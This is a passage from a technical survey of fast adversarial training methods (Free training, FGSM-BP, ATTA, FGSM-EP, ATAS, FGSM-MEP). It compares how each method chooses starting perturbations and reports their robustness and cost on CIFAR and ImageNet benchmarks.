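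The perturbation carries over from one batch to the next. The published algorithm sets δ to zero before all the loops, and the text describes the old perturbation as a warm start for the new batch. Likewise, the ImageNet code from Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2019) creates a block of zeros for 256 images when the program starts and reuses that block across batches and epochs. The tenth image of a new batch therefore starts with the perturbation left from the tenth image of the previous batch.

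For example, one pixel's gradient is positive for the image in batch A and negative for the image in batch B. The limit is 8, in units of 1/255, and m is 3.

| Batch and replay | Perturbation during the weight update | Sign of gradient | Perturbation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0 | + | 8 |
| A, second | 8 | + | 8 |
| A, third | 8 | + | 8 |
| B, first | 8 | − | 0 |
| B, second | 0 | − | −8 |
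| B, third | −8 | − | −8 |

Each pass computes the gradients for both the weights and the perturbation, so the weights always train on the perturbation from one step earlier. On its first replay, batch B trains with batch A's perturbation, which points the wrong way for this pixel. Reversing it takes two steps, so the weights don't train on the harmful value until the third replay. The last perturbation step on each batch affects training only on the next batch.

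The perturbation at the pixel also stays at −8, 0 or 8 throughout a run, because it starts at zero and every step has the full length ε.

### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a residual network with extra channels in each layer, at the usual limit of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
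| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

With eight replays on CIFAR-10, Free training was one percentage point more robust than Mądry and colleagues' PGD model and took about a seventh of the time. On CIFAR-100, it beat seven-step PGD in clean accuracy (62.13% against 59.87%) and in accuracy under PGD-20 (25.88% against 22.76%). *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reported similar robust accuracies for Free training with a comparable network, 46.13% on CIFAR-10 and 25.37% on CIFAR-100.

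Like FGSM-RS, Free training compares less well with a better PGD baseline. With the faster settings of Wong and colleagues, Free training reached 46.18% and seven-step PGD reached 50.69%. Jia and colleagues used a smaller network and found a wider gap under AutoAttack, with 48.68% for PGD training and 42.17% for Free training at the best checkpoints.

The savings mattered most on ImageNet. According to Shafahi and colleagues, one earlier attempt at robust ImageNet training had used 53 graphics cards and another had used 128. Free training took about two days on four cards. With perturbations limited to 2/255, accuracy under PGD-50 was 36.34% with two replays, 43.39% with four, 41.90% with six and 40.01% with eight.

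They also compared Free training with two-step PGD on ImageNet at 4/255. Two-step PGD reached 64.13% clean accuracy and 36.35% under PGD-50, against 60.21% and 31.88% for Free training with four replays, but it took 10,435 minutes instead of 3,016. With a much deeper network, ResNet-152, Free training nearly matched its accuracy under PGD-50, reaching 36.04% in roughly 7,200 minutes.

### What the replays cost

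Dividing the epochs by m means the model goes through the dataset fewer times. The ImageNet code divides 90 epochs by four replays and rounds up to 23 passes. It crops and flips each image at random when it loads a batch, and all four replays use the same crop. So the model trains on 23 versions of each image, compared with 90 in an ordinary 90-epoch run.

To isolate the effect of repetition, Shafahi and colleagues replayed batches in ordinary training, without any attack. Clean accuracy fell a little for small m and steeply for large m. Even at m = 16 it stayed above the clean accuracy of a model trained with seven-step PGD, so they considered the loss acceptable. They also worried about forgetting, because if all the informative images of one class fell in the first few batches, the rest of a long epoch would contain nothing useful about that class. *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training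 to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020) adds that repeating a batch with too many images of one class could make the model overfit to that class.

Raising m gives the attack more steps on each batch, but the model then trains on fewer distinct batches. This would explain why robustness peaks at m = 8 on CIFAR-10 and m = 4 on ImageNet, and declines at higher values.

The repetition also uses up much of the time saved by sharing the backward pass. Wong and colleagues measured how long each method took to reach 45% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, using the same faster settings for all methods. For Free training, an epoch here means one replay of every batch.

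| Method | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from a random start | 15 | 25.36 | 6.34 |
| Free, m = 8 | 80 | 13.08 | 17.44 |
| Seven-step PGD | 10 | 104.94 | 17.49 |

An epoch of Free training takes about half as long as an epoch of FGSM training, as expected from the number of passes, but Free training needs five times as many epochs. Overall, it is no faster than PGD training. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the rising and falling learning rate, which helped Free training less than it helped FGSM and PGD.

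On ImageNet at 4/255, Wong and colleagues' FGSM model with random starts reached 30.18% robust accuracy in 12.14 hours, while Free training reached 31.08% in 52.20 hours. Free training also had higher clean accuracy, 60.42% against 55.45%. Much of the time difference comes from shortcuts such as training on small images first. When Wong and colleagues gave Free training the same shortcuts and amount of computation, its robust accuracy fell to between 27% and 28%, though they had not tuned it for those settings.

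Free training is still used to get a robust model with little compute. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), for example, used it for all of its adversarially trained networks.

### The objection to unmatched starts

Wong and colleagues doubted that a perturbation made for other images is a good start, and suspected that any non-zero start would work just as well. To test this, they added Free training's start, the perturbation from the previous batch, to plain FGSM training, which uses each batch only once.

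All three runs below used a step of 8/255 for 30 epochs, and the figures are averages over three seeds.

| Start | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-50, ten restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Uniform noise | 85.32% | 44.01% |

The perturbation carried over from the previous batch avoided the total failure of the zero start. But it did 1.6 points worse than random noise, and it should have done better if it held useful information about how to attack the new images. For short runs at this one limit, the objection looks right.

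The length of the perturbations suggests why the two non-zero starts are so close. As in the pixel trace, suppose every value is −ε, 0 or ε, and suppose that the sign of the gradient on the new image is unrelated to the value carried over. A pixel at 0 always moves to a limit. A pixel at a limit stays there half the time and goes back to 0 the other half. If p is the share of pixels at 0 once things settle down, then

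p = ½ (1 − p), so p = 1/3

Two thirds of the pixels are at the limit, and the expected squared length is (2/3)dε², the same as for uniform noise with the same step. Starting from an unrelated perturbation therefore shortens the final one as much as starting from noise does. On Andriushchenko and Flammarion's account, shorter perturbations delay collapse, so the two starts should protect a model about equally well.

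The same calculation casts doubt on Wong and colleagues' explanation that zero starts fail because they produce no values between zero and the limit. A start carried over from the previous batch, with a step of ε, produces almost no such values either, and neither does Free training. Starting the first batch from noise wouldn't change this for long. Each later step has an even chance of clipping a pixel to the limit, which erases its noise, so after ten batches only about one pixel in a thousand would still hold an in-between value.

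The objection applies mainly to the first replay of each batch in Free training. With m = 8, the other seven replays start from a perturbation computed for the same images only one weight update earlier, much as the second step of two-step PGD starts from the result of the first. Wong and colleagues' experiment removed those replays, so it doesn't show whether they help. Resetting δ at each new batch, while leaving the rest of Free training unchanged, would isolate the effect of starting from a perturbation computed for other images.

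Some perturbations work on many images, and Teymourian and colleagues mention these universal perturbations in their description of Free training. A perturbation left over from the previous batch might contain a universal component that helps the next attack, even though it was made for different images. Any such benefit must have been small in Wong and colleagues' runs, though, because the carried-over start did no better than noise.

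*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a similar problem outside image classification. It trains a method for interpreting language models against an adversary whose settings persist across batches, with three optimisation steps on each batch. The paper calls this efficient but "not principled", because training might trap the adversary in a poor local optimum and make the adversarial loss useless. For evaluation, it therefore reinitialises the adversary on every batch and gives it more steps.

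### FGSM-BP: the carried start without replays

Jia and colleagues went back to the previous batch's perturbation as one of three ways to get an adversarial start without an extra gradient. Jia, Zhang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for “Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training”*, give the procedure for FGSM-BP:

1. For the first batch of an epoch, draw the starting perturbations from uniform noise in [−ε, ε]. For every later batch, take them from the store.
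2. Compute the loss gradient at the images plus their starting perturbations.
3. Take one step of length α along its sign, and clip to [−ε, ε].
4. Overwrite the store with the finished perturbations.
5. Update the weights on the perturbed images, with a consistency penalty added to the loss.

Unlike Free training, FGSM-BP uses each batch once and finishes the attack before it updates the weights. This takes a second forward and backward pass, as in other single-step training, but each weight update then uses a perturbation that has had at least one attack step on the image it is added to.

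Batches are random, so the stored perturbations don't match the new images, and a perturbation computed for a ship may be applied to a frog. Suppose the step size is 8 and the ship's perturbation is 8 at some pixel. If the frog's gradient is positive there, the perturbation stays at 8, and if it is negative, the perturbation becomes 0. Where the ship's perturbation is 0, it moves by the full 8 in the direction of the frog's gradient. No pixel's perturbation ends up with the opposite sign to the gradient at the start, but many end up at 0 because the step only cancelled the ship's perturbation.

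Jia and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for carried starts, including unmatched ones. They derive an upper bound of ε/√d on the expected Euclidean length of the perturbation. This is far below the corresponding bound for random starts, which they interpret as faster convergence to a local optimum. They assume that the whole perturbation stays within a Euclidean distance ε of its start, but the algorithm doesn't impose this condition because it limits each pixel separately. A perturbation with a single pixel at the limit has a length of at least ε, which exceeds the bound. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 coordinates, the two-thirds estimate above gives a typical length of about 45ε. The bound therefore doesn't apply to the perturbations that FGSM-BP makes.

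The experiments provide better support. On CIFAR-10, without the penalty, FGSM-BP had an AutoAttack accuracy of 43.30% at its best checkpoint and 42.08% after 110 epochs. In the same setting, FGSM-RS peaked lower and then collapsed. It had not collapsed in Wong and colleagues' 30 epochs, so their test could have been too short to show this benefit.

The comparison with FGSM-RS doesn't quite prove that the carried start is responsible. Jia and colleagues ran FGSM-RS with its recommended step of 1.25ε, while their analysis of FGSM-BP assumes a step of at most ε. If the experiments followed the analysis, FGSM-BP also had shorter perturbations, and a random start with the same shorter step would have been a fairer comparison. There is also little sign that matching the start to the image matters here. FGSM-EP, which gives each image its own perturbation from the previous epoch, reached 43.39%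 at its best checkpoint without the penalty, only 0.09 points more than FGSM-BP.

### FGSM-BP on ImageNet

Memory kept Jia and colleagues from running their other two methods on ImageNet. A training crop has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values. At four bytes per value, a batch of 256 perturbations takes about 154 megabytes. One perturbation for every training image would take over 600 gigabytes. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 small training images, the same store takes only about 0.6 gigabytes. (Batch momentum, a later variant in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), also needs to store data for only one batch.)

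The ImageNet models were ResNet-50 networks, with four replays for Free training. The table gives accuracy under PGD-50 at each perturbation limit.

| Method | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 48.67% | 32.66% | 0.00% | 44.5 |
| Free, m = 4 | 48.28% | 33.08% | 12.92% | 127.7 |
| FGSM-BP | 49.10% | 34.93% | 14.33% | 63.7 |

FGSM-BP had the highest robustness at every limit and, by a small margin, the highest clean accuracy. At 2/255 the methods were within a point of each other. The comparison is most informative at 8/255, where FGSM-RS collapsed but both methods that take their starts from the previous batch kept some robustness. FGSM-RS and FGSM-BP had nearly the same clean accuracy at that limit, 53.89% and 53.96%.

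At 4/255, multi-step PGD training reached 35.41% accuracy under PGD-50 and 59.19% on clean images after 211.2 hours, according to *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The same table repeats the earlier FGSM-BP figures under the general label FGSM-PGI, including a clean accuracy of 64.32%. FGSM-BP therefore came within half a point of PGD training's robustness in less than a third of the time, and its clean accuracy was about five points higher.

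It is hard to say how much of this comes from the start, because the ImageNet runs appear to include the consistency penalty. FGSM-BP took 1.43 times as long as FGSM-RS on ImageNet, the same ratio as on CIFAR-10 with the penalty. Without the penalty, the two methods took the same time on CIFAR-10. The penalty also stopped random starts from collapsing on CIFAR-10, so it could account for the whole difference between 14.33% and 0.00%. Running FGSM-RS with the penalty on ImageNet would show how much the start contributes.

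The model trained with Free training scored 19.46% under PGD-10 but 12.92% with forty more attack steps, a drop of about a third. Jia and colleagues do not report AutoAttack results for ImageNet, and a stronger attack might lower both the 12.92% and the 14.33% for FGSM-BP.

The 127.7 hours listed for Free training looks too high. With the epochs divided by m, as Shafahi and colleagues intended, Free training runs one forward-backward pass for every two that FGSM-RS runs, so it should finish in about half the time. In Jia and colleagues' ImageNet runs, it took almost three times as long. On CIFAR-10 it took 215 minutes to FGSM-RS's 51, a ratio of 4.2, and eight replays in each of the 110 epochs would give a ratio of 4. Jia and colleagues apparently didn't divide the number of epochs. If so, 127.7 hours greatly overstates how long Free training takes as designed, and the accuracy beside it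 comes from a much longer run than the design calls for.

Two entries for FGSM-BP on other datasets look like copying errors. The CIFAR-100 table lists a clean accuracy of 83.82% for the last checkpoint, but the best checkpoint has 57.58% and no other method in the table exceeds 61%. The same 83.82% appears in the CIFAR-10 table as the final clean accuracy of FGSM-RS. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the best-checkpoint rows for FGSM-BP and FGSM-EP are identical for clean accuracy and all five attacks, while their last-checkpoint rows differ. One row is probably a copy of the other, but it is unclear which, so neither can support a comparison between matched and unmatched starts.

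## Starts taken from the previous epoch: ATTA and FGSM-EP

FGSM-BP starts each image from a perturbation made for a different one. Another option is to store one perturbation per training image and reuse it when the image appears in the next epoch. This start was computed for the same image, but with older weights. With 50,000 CIFAR-10 images in batches of 128, the optimiser makes 391 updates between two visits to the same image.

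In 2020, Haizhong Zheng and colleagues proposed Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples (ATTA), which uses this kind of start. FGSM-EP, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2022, is similar but always takes one gradient step each time it visits an example.

### Transfer between neighbouring epochs

An adversarial example transfers when it fools a model other than the one used to compute it. Zheng and colleagues found high transfer between models from neighbouring epochs of a single training run. Examples made in one epoch still fooled the model in later epochs. The previous epoch's perturbation should therefore still fool the current model, so a new gradient step only has to improve it.

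In *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Liu and He (2024) measured in more detail how similar perturbations are from one epoch to the next. They trained the language model BERT to classify film reviews, adding perturbations to the word vectors, and in every epoch they computed one-step perturbations for the same 1,000 test reviews. Between consecutive epochs, the perturbation kept its sign in 77% to 97% of the dimensions, compared with about 50% expected for unrelated perturbations.

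If every dimension mattered equally and the loss were linear, a stored perturbation with 77% of its signs still correct would keep 54% of its effect, because the wrong 23% would cancel an equal number of correct ones. With 97% correct, it would keep 94%. Fewer signs may stay correct in image classifiers, because most adversarially trained image models start from random weights, while BERT starts from pre-trained weights that fine-tuning changes only moderately, and because image training also crops and flips its inputs.

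### How the attack gains strength over epochs

With one step per epoch, ATTA's update for an image is

δₑ = clip( δₑ₋₁ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δₑ₋₁, y)), −ε, ε )

where e counts epochs. This is the PGD formula, except that consecutive steps are an epoch apart and the weights θ change in between. On the bent two-pixel surface from the first section, with the weights held fixed, steps of 4 from a zero start go to (4, 4), (8, 0), (8, −4) and (8, −8). The rise in loss on the four visits is 5.6, 16, 24.8 and 33.6, which is the maximum.

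The usual step for one-step ATTA on CIFAR-10 is 4/255, half the perturbation limit. Suppose an image's first perturbation is uniform noise between −8 and 8, in units of 1/255, and each pixel's gradient keeps its sign. The table gives the average distance a pixel has moved in the direction that raises the loss.

| Visit to the image | Average push | Pixels at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.5 | 25% |
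| Second | 6.0 | 50% |
| Third | 7.5 | 75% |
| Fourth | 8.0 | 100% |

A fresh random start with the same step would give 3.5 in every epoch. FGSM-RS, with its longer step of 10, gives 6.9. ATTA's perturbations are therefore stronger than those of FGSM-RS from the third visit on, even though each step is less than half as long. With the shorter step, the gradient also has to stay accurate over a distance of only 4 instead of 10.

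Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, describe the whole procedure as a single optimisation over the weights and the perturbations of all the training images. Each update changes the weights to lower the loss and changes only the current batch's perturbations to raise it. They prove that the average error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of updates. The proof assumes that the loss is convex in the weights and concave in the pixels, and neither assumption holds for a neural network.

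### Crops, flips and resets

Standard CIFAR-10 training pads each image by four pixels on every side, takes a random 32 × 32 crop and flips it left to right half the time. With 81 possible crops and two orientations, each image has 162 views, so the chance of getting the same view in two successive epochs is less than 1%. FGSM perturbations can change sign from one pixel to the next, so a stored perturbation that is off by even a pixel or two matches the image much less well.

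ATTA therefore transforms the perturbation along with the image. One way to do this is to keep each perturbation in the coordinates of the padded 40 × 40 image:

1. Cut and flip the stored perturbation exactly as the image.
2. Add it to the crop and take the gradient step.
3. Undo the flip and write the result back to the same place in the store.

Two random crops of the same image share 82% of their pixels on average. The other 18% start from values at least two epochs old or from the initial noise.

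ATTA also discards the stored perturbations every few epochs and starts again. This removes directions computed with much older weights, but it also weakens the attack somewhat. In the example above, an image needs four visits to regain full strength, so with a reset every ten epochs, its average push would be 7.3 instead of 8. Huang and colleagues also saw the size of the input gradients jump at each reset.

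### ATTA compared with PGD and random starts

Zheng and colleagues reported that ATTA could match the robustness of the best existing methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 12 to 14 times less training time, and that its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was up to 7.2% higher than theirs. Using fewer attack steps explains only part of the time reduction on CIFAR-10, because PGD-10 takes only 5.5 times as many passes per batch as one-step ATTA. The rest of the reduction must come from training for fewer epochs or comparing against a slow baseline.

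Huang and colleagues measured a smaller saving. Training one-step ATTA for 30 epochs took 0.30 hours with a ResNet-18, against 1.23 hours for PGD-10. With a Wide ResNet, the times were 1.70 and 8.49 hours. The speedups are 4.1 and 5.0, close to those expected from the number of passes. The table gives their AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10 for models trained without early stopping, each tested at the perturbation limit used in its training.

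| Method | ResNet-18, 8/255 | ResNet-18, 12/255 | ResNet-18, 16/255 | Wide ResNet, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 42.95% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ATTA, one step | 42.51% | 27.85% | 17.02% | 46.84% |
| PGD-10 | 45.97% | 32.99% | 23.34% | 51.27% |

ATTA is slightly worse than FGSM-RS in the first column, where random starts don't collapse, but better in the other three, where FGSM-RS has no robustness left. The two methods differ in step size as well as start, so ATTA's shorter step may be much of the reason it avoids collapse. But a random start with such a short step would make a weak attack, and carrying the perturbation over makes the short step usable. ATTA still trails PGD-10 in every column, by 3.5 points at 8/255 on the smaller network and by 6.3 at 16/255.

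On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, ATTA did beat a random start that hadn't collapsed, with 21.03% against 19.73% for the ResNet-18. PGD-10 reached 23.04%.

Huang and colleagues reduced storage on ImageNet by shrinking each perturbation from 224 × 224 to 32 × 32 before storing it, then enlarging it when the image was next used. This cut the storage needed by a factor of 49. At 2/255, ATTA with these coarse perturbations reached an AutoAttack accuracy of 36.08% with a ResNet-18, against 33.28% for FGSM-RS. With a ResNet-50, ATTA reached 45.00% and FGSM-RS 43.58%. At 4/255, the ResNet-50 trained with FGSM-RS collapsed, while the one trained with ATTA reached 29.46%. A start can apparently be useful without being accurate to the pixel, at least on large images.

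### FGSM-EP: one stored perturbation and one step

Jia and colleagues' FGSM-EP uses the same single step and consistency penalty as FGSM-BP, but it stores one perturbation for every training image. The attack on each image starts from uniform noise in the first epoch and from that image's stored perturbation in every later epoch.

The trace below shows three pixels of one image over three epochs, with a limit and step size of 8. Each entry gives the sign of the gradient and then the perturbation that the model trains on, which is also the start for the next epoch.

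| Pixel | Initial noise | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +, 8 | +, 8 | +, 8 |
| B | −5 | +, 3 | −, −5 | −, −8 |
| C | 2 | −, −6 | −, −8 | +, 0 |

Pixel A's gradient never changes sign, so the perturbation reaches the limit at once and stays there. Pixel B's gradient reverses in the second epoch. The old value of 3 offsets part of the new step, so the perturbation doesn't reach −8 until the third epoch. Pixel C's gradient reverses in the third epoch, when the perturbation starts at the limit. The new step only cancels the old value, so the model trains on the unaltered pixel in that epoch.

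Unlike ATTA, FGSM-EP's printed procedure neither resets the stored perturbations nor maps them through crops and flips. If the training code omits the mapping too, nearly every start is misaligned with its image, and FGSM-EP becomes much like FGSM-BP. That could explain why their scores are so similar.

The table gives Jia and colleagues' AutoAttack accuracies for a ResNet-18 after 110 epochs at 8/255. Both FGSM-BP and FGSM-EP include the penalty.

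| Method | CIFAR-10, best | CIFAR-10, last | CIFAR-100, best | CIFAR-100, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 37.07% | 0.00% | 18.29% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-BP | 47.47% | 47.17% | 23.63% | 23.43% |
| FGSM-EP | 47.94% | 46.83% | 24.39% | 24.39% |
| PGD training | 48.68% | 48.93% | 25.48% | 25.48% |

FGSM-EP comes within about a point of PGD training at the best checkpoints. It is less clear whether matching starts to images helps. On CIFAR-10, FGSM-EP is half a point ahead of FGSM-BP at the best checkpoint and a third of a point behind at the last. On CIFAR-100, it leads by 0.8 points at the best checkpoint and 1.0 at the last. The table has one figure per entry and no spread across seeds, so differences this small could be due to chance.

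On CIFAR-10, FGSM-EP's AutoAttack accuracy fell from 47.94% at the best checkpoint to 46.83% at the last. This drop is far too small to be a collapse, but it does not show up under weaker attacks. Between the same checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-50 rose from 53.27% to 53.63%, so the gap between the two tests grew from 5.3 points to 6.8. The model had become better at resisting PGD without becoming more robust. Clean accuracy also fell, from 82.75% to 81.27%.

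The choice of checkpoint is also odd. Jia and colleagues select the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD-10, but that accuracy was 54.80% at the "best" checkpoint and 55.07% at the last. By this rule, they should have chosen the last checkpoint, which would make the headline figure for FGSM-EP 46.83%, lower than FGSM-BP's 47.47%.

Without the penalty, accuracy fell from 43.39% to 42.84% under AutoAttack and from 45.97% to 44.97% under PGD-50. The two scores therefore diverge only in the run with the penalty.

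### Staleness

Pixels B and C show the main weakness of a start from the previous epoch. The weights have changed since the last visit, so a stored value can point in a direction that no longer raises the loss. How much this matters depends on how often the gradient changes sign between visits and how far one step can move a pixel.

A simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Let q be the chance that a pixel's gradient changes sign between visits, and assume that it doesn't depend on the stored value. With a step of 8, every pixel soon ends each visit either at the limit in the harmful direction or at 0. A pixel gets to 0 only when it was at the limit and its gradient reversed. If p is the share of pixels at 0, then

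p = q (1 − p), so p = q / (1 + q)

and the average push is 8(1 − p) = 8/(1 + q). For an unrelated start, q is ½ and p is one third, the figure for the previous-batch start in the last section. The same reasoning for a step of 4, which leaves pixels at −4, 0, 4 or 8 relative to the current gradient, gives 8/(1 + 3q).

| Gradient signs unchanged since last visit | Average push, step 4 | Average push, step 8 |
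|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| 77% | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| 97% | 7.3 | 7.8 |
| Fresh random start instead | 3.5 | 6.0 |

Yang and colleagues' range of 77% to 97% is for text, so it is only a guide here. On this estimate, a carried start makes a stronger attack than a random start with the same step if more than 57% of the signs persist when the step is 4, or more than 67% when it is 8. To beat FGSM-RS with its step of 10, about 95% must persist when the carried start's step is 4, and about 84% when it is 8. If image gradients persist less than these levels, that would explain why ATTA doesn't beat FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

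A longer step corrects stale values faster. When the gradient reverses at a pixel that was at the limit of 8, a step of 4 leaves the pixel at 4 in the wrong direction, so the model trains on a change that lowers its loss. The pixel takes four visits to reach the opposite limit, compared with two for a step of 8. If 77% of signs persisted from one visit to the next, about 14% of pixels would point the wrong way at any time with the shorter step, and none with the longer one.

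But starting from the previous epoch's perturbation doesn't by itself prevent catastrophic overfitting with long steps. When Huang and colleagues increased ATTA's step size, the attack got closer to PGD-10 and robustness improved at first, but then accuracy under PGD suddenly dropped to nearly zero.

Resets remove stale values by discarding all stored values, including those that are still right. In the simple model, replacing a useful carried start with a fresh one weakens the next attack. If resets improve training, the benefit must come from something the simple model does not include, such as more varied examples or the removal of perturbations that have built up around a poor local maximum over several visits.

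### A separate step size for each image

Huang and colleagues found that some images cause collapse more easily than others. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by the average size of their input gradients and trained FGSM-RS with a step of 14/255 to cause collapse. The loss surface became distorted first around the 10% of images with the largest gradients. At larger step sizes, training only on large-gradient images caused collapse sooner than training only on small-gradient ones, and ATTA showed the same pattern at 12/255.

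Their method, ATAS, keeps ATTA's stored perturbations, mapping and resets, and gives each image its own step:

vₑ = β vₑ₋₁ + (1 − β) ‖∇ₓL‖²

αₑ = γ / (c + √vₑ)

Here v is a running average of the squared gradient length at the image's starting perturbation. On CIFAR-10, β is 0.5, c is 0.01 and γ/c is 16/255. An image with almost no gradient gets a step of 16/255, one with √v = 0.01 gets 8/255, and one with √v = 0.03 gets 4/255. The attack has already computed the gradient, so adjusting the step needs no extra pass through the network.

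On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, ATAS reached 45.38% AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, compared with 42.51% for ATTA. This was only 0.6 points below PGD-10. At 16/255, ATAS reached 21.09% and ATTA 17.02%. With the Wide ResNet at 8/255, ATAS reached 48.72% and ATTA 46.84%. On ImageNet at 2/255, ATAS was about one point better than ATTA with both networks.

Huang and colleagues credit the adaptive step, since it is the only difference between the two methods. But ATAS also takes longer steps on average. In one run they averaged 9.3/255, more than twice the fixed 4/255 that ATTA used in the comparison. Lengthening ATTA's fixed step isn't an alternative, though, because ATTA collapsed with a step of 8/255, while ATAS did not collapse.

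The adaptive step also stopped collapse when combined with random starts on the Wide ResNet. The carried start allows stronger perturbations for images with large gradients. These images get short steps, which can't make a strong perturbation from fresh noise. If each step starts from the previous epoch's perturbation, the perturbation can still reach any point within the limit over several epochs.

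### Perturbations carried between epochs in later work

Yang and colleagues use a different start in their text method, which carries over only the sign of each stored value. They draw a new random size for every dimension:

δ⁰ = U(0, ε₀) · sign(δ′) / √(nd)

Here δ′ is the perturbation from the previous epoch, U(0, ε₀) is uniform noise between 0 and ε₀, n is the number of words and d is the number of dimensions per word. Perturbations can't gain strength over epochs as they do in ATTA, but an outdated sign does less harm, because the gradient step can reverse it whenever the random size is smaller than the step. BERT had less need to accumulate steps, because one-step and multi-step perturbations already agreed in sign in over 90% of dimensions.

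A variant goes further by computing new perturbations only every few epochs and training on the stored ones in between. Refreshing them every second epoch, for instance, takes an average of 1.5 backward passes per example instead of 2. Yang and colleagues report that robustness doesn't fall much, which is further evidence that old perturbations stay useful in text models.

*MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025) adds adversarial examples from earlier epochs to the training loss instead of starting new attacks from them. This is meant to keep a model from losing robustness to the previous epoch's examples while it learns to resist the new ones. The paper illustrates the problem with a small network that separates two classes of points in a plane. In epoch 116, the decision boundary shifted to fit that epoch's adversarial examples, and the network misclassified more of those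 from epoch 115.

Such forgetting would help ATTA, because a stored perturbation that fools the model again makes a good start. MemLoss handles staleness by multiplying each old example's term in the loss by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the current model gives to the correct class. An old example that no longer fools the model thus has little influence, so MemLoss doesn't need a reset.

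Starts built up over epochs were still competitive in 2026. Pan and Yao's benchmark includes a form of FGSM-PGI that they describe as using gradient information accumulated over training. It reached an AutoAttack accuracy of 49.89% on CIFAR-10 (standard deviation 0.08 points over three seeds), compared with 47.77% for N-FGSM. The result doesn't isolate the effect of the start, since FGSM-PGI also uses a penalty, and the benchmark includes neither ATTA nor ATAS.

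## Momentum over past gradients: FGSM-MEP and batch momentum

A single unusual gradient can spoil a starting perturbation reused from the previous epoch. Optimisers handle noisy gradients with momentum, a running sum in which older gradients gradually lose weight. FGSM-MEP, the one Jia and colleagues recommend of their three methods, is meant to do the same for the starting perturbation by using an image's gradients from all previous epochs.

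### The update rule

Each time an image comes up, FGSM-MEP computes one gradient and makes four updates:

s = sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + ηₑ, y))

mₑ₊₁ = μ mₑ + s

δₑ₊₁ = clip( ηₑ + α s, −ε, ε )

ηₑ₊₁ = clip( ηₑ + α · sign(mₑ₊₁), −ε, ε )

Here ηₑ is the image's stored start, s holds the signs of the new gradient, and m is the momentum. The decay factor μ sets how quickly old signs lose weight, and Jia and colleagues use 0.3. The model trains on δ, which comes from the same step as in FGSM-EP. The last line takes a second step from ηₑ, in the direction of the momentum, and stores the result as the start for the next epoch.

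In the first epoch, the start is uniform noise and there is no momentum. According to the supplement, the procedure then stores s as the momentum and the finished perturbation as the next start.

The extra updates take almost no time. Without the consistency penalty, FGSM-MEP trained for 51 minutes on CIFAR-10, the same as FGSM-RS. But it needs more memory, because it stores both a start and a momentum value for every pixel of every training image. For CIFAR-10, the two arrays take about 1.2 gigabytes. In the benchmark by Pan and Yao, peak memory was 2.54 gigabytes for FGSM-PGI and 1.39 for FGSM-RS. The difference of 1.15 gigabytes is close to the size of the two arrays, so their version of FGSM-PGI is probably FGSM-MEP. For ImageNet, the arrays would take over 1.2 terabytes.

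### Results against PGD training

The figures below are AutoAttack accuracies at 8/255 after 110 epochs of training, with a ResNet-18 for the two CIFAR datasets and a close variant for Tiny ImageNet. FGSM-MEP includes the penalty.

| Dataset | FGSM-MEP, best / last | PGD training, best / last | Minutes, FGSM-MEP | Minutes, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.00% / 49.00% | 48.68% / 48.93% | 73 | 265 |
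| CIFAR-100 | 25.67% / 25.42% | 25.48% / 25.48% | 83 | 284 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 17.56% / 15.50% | 16.00% / 12.84% | 458 | 1,833 |

FGSM-MEP is about as robust as PGD training on the CIFAR datasets and more robust on Tiny ImageNet, and it trains in roughly a quarter of the time. Clean accuracy is also similar, at 81.72% for FGSM-MEP and 82.32% for PGD training on CIFAR-10, and 58.78% and 57.52% on CIFAR-100.

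FGSM-MEP compares less well, however, under AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack than PGD-50. On CIFAR-10, it leads by 1.6 points under PGD-50 but by only 0.3 under AutoAttack. With a Wide ResNet, Jia and colleagues report that FGSM-MEP beats PGD training under PGD-50 (56.40% to 54.87%) but trails it under AutoAttack (50.11% to 51.67%).

In a shorter run with a learning rate that rises and falls, FGSM-MEP reached an AutoAttack accuracy of 46.65% on CIFAR-10 in 22 minutes. FGSM-RS, which didn't collapse in this run, reached 42.92% in 15 minutes. On CIFAR-100, FGSM-MEP reached 23.00% and FGSM-RS reached 20.66%.

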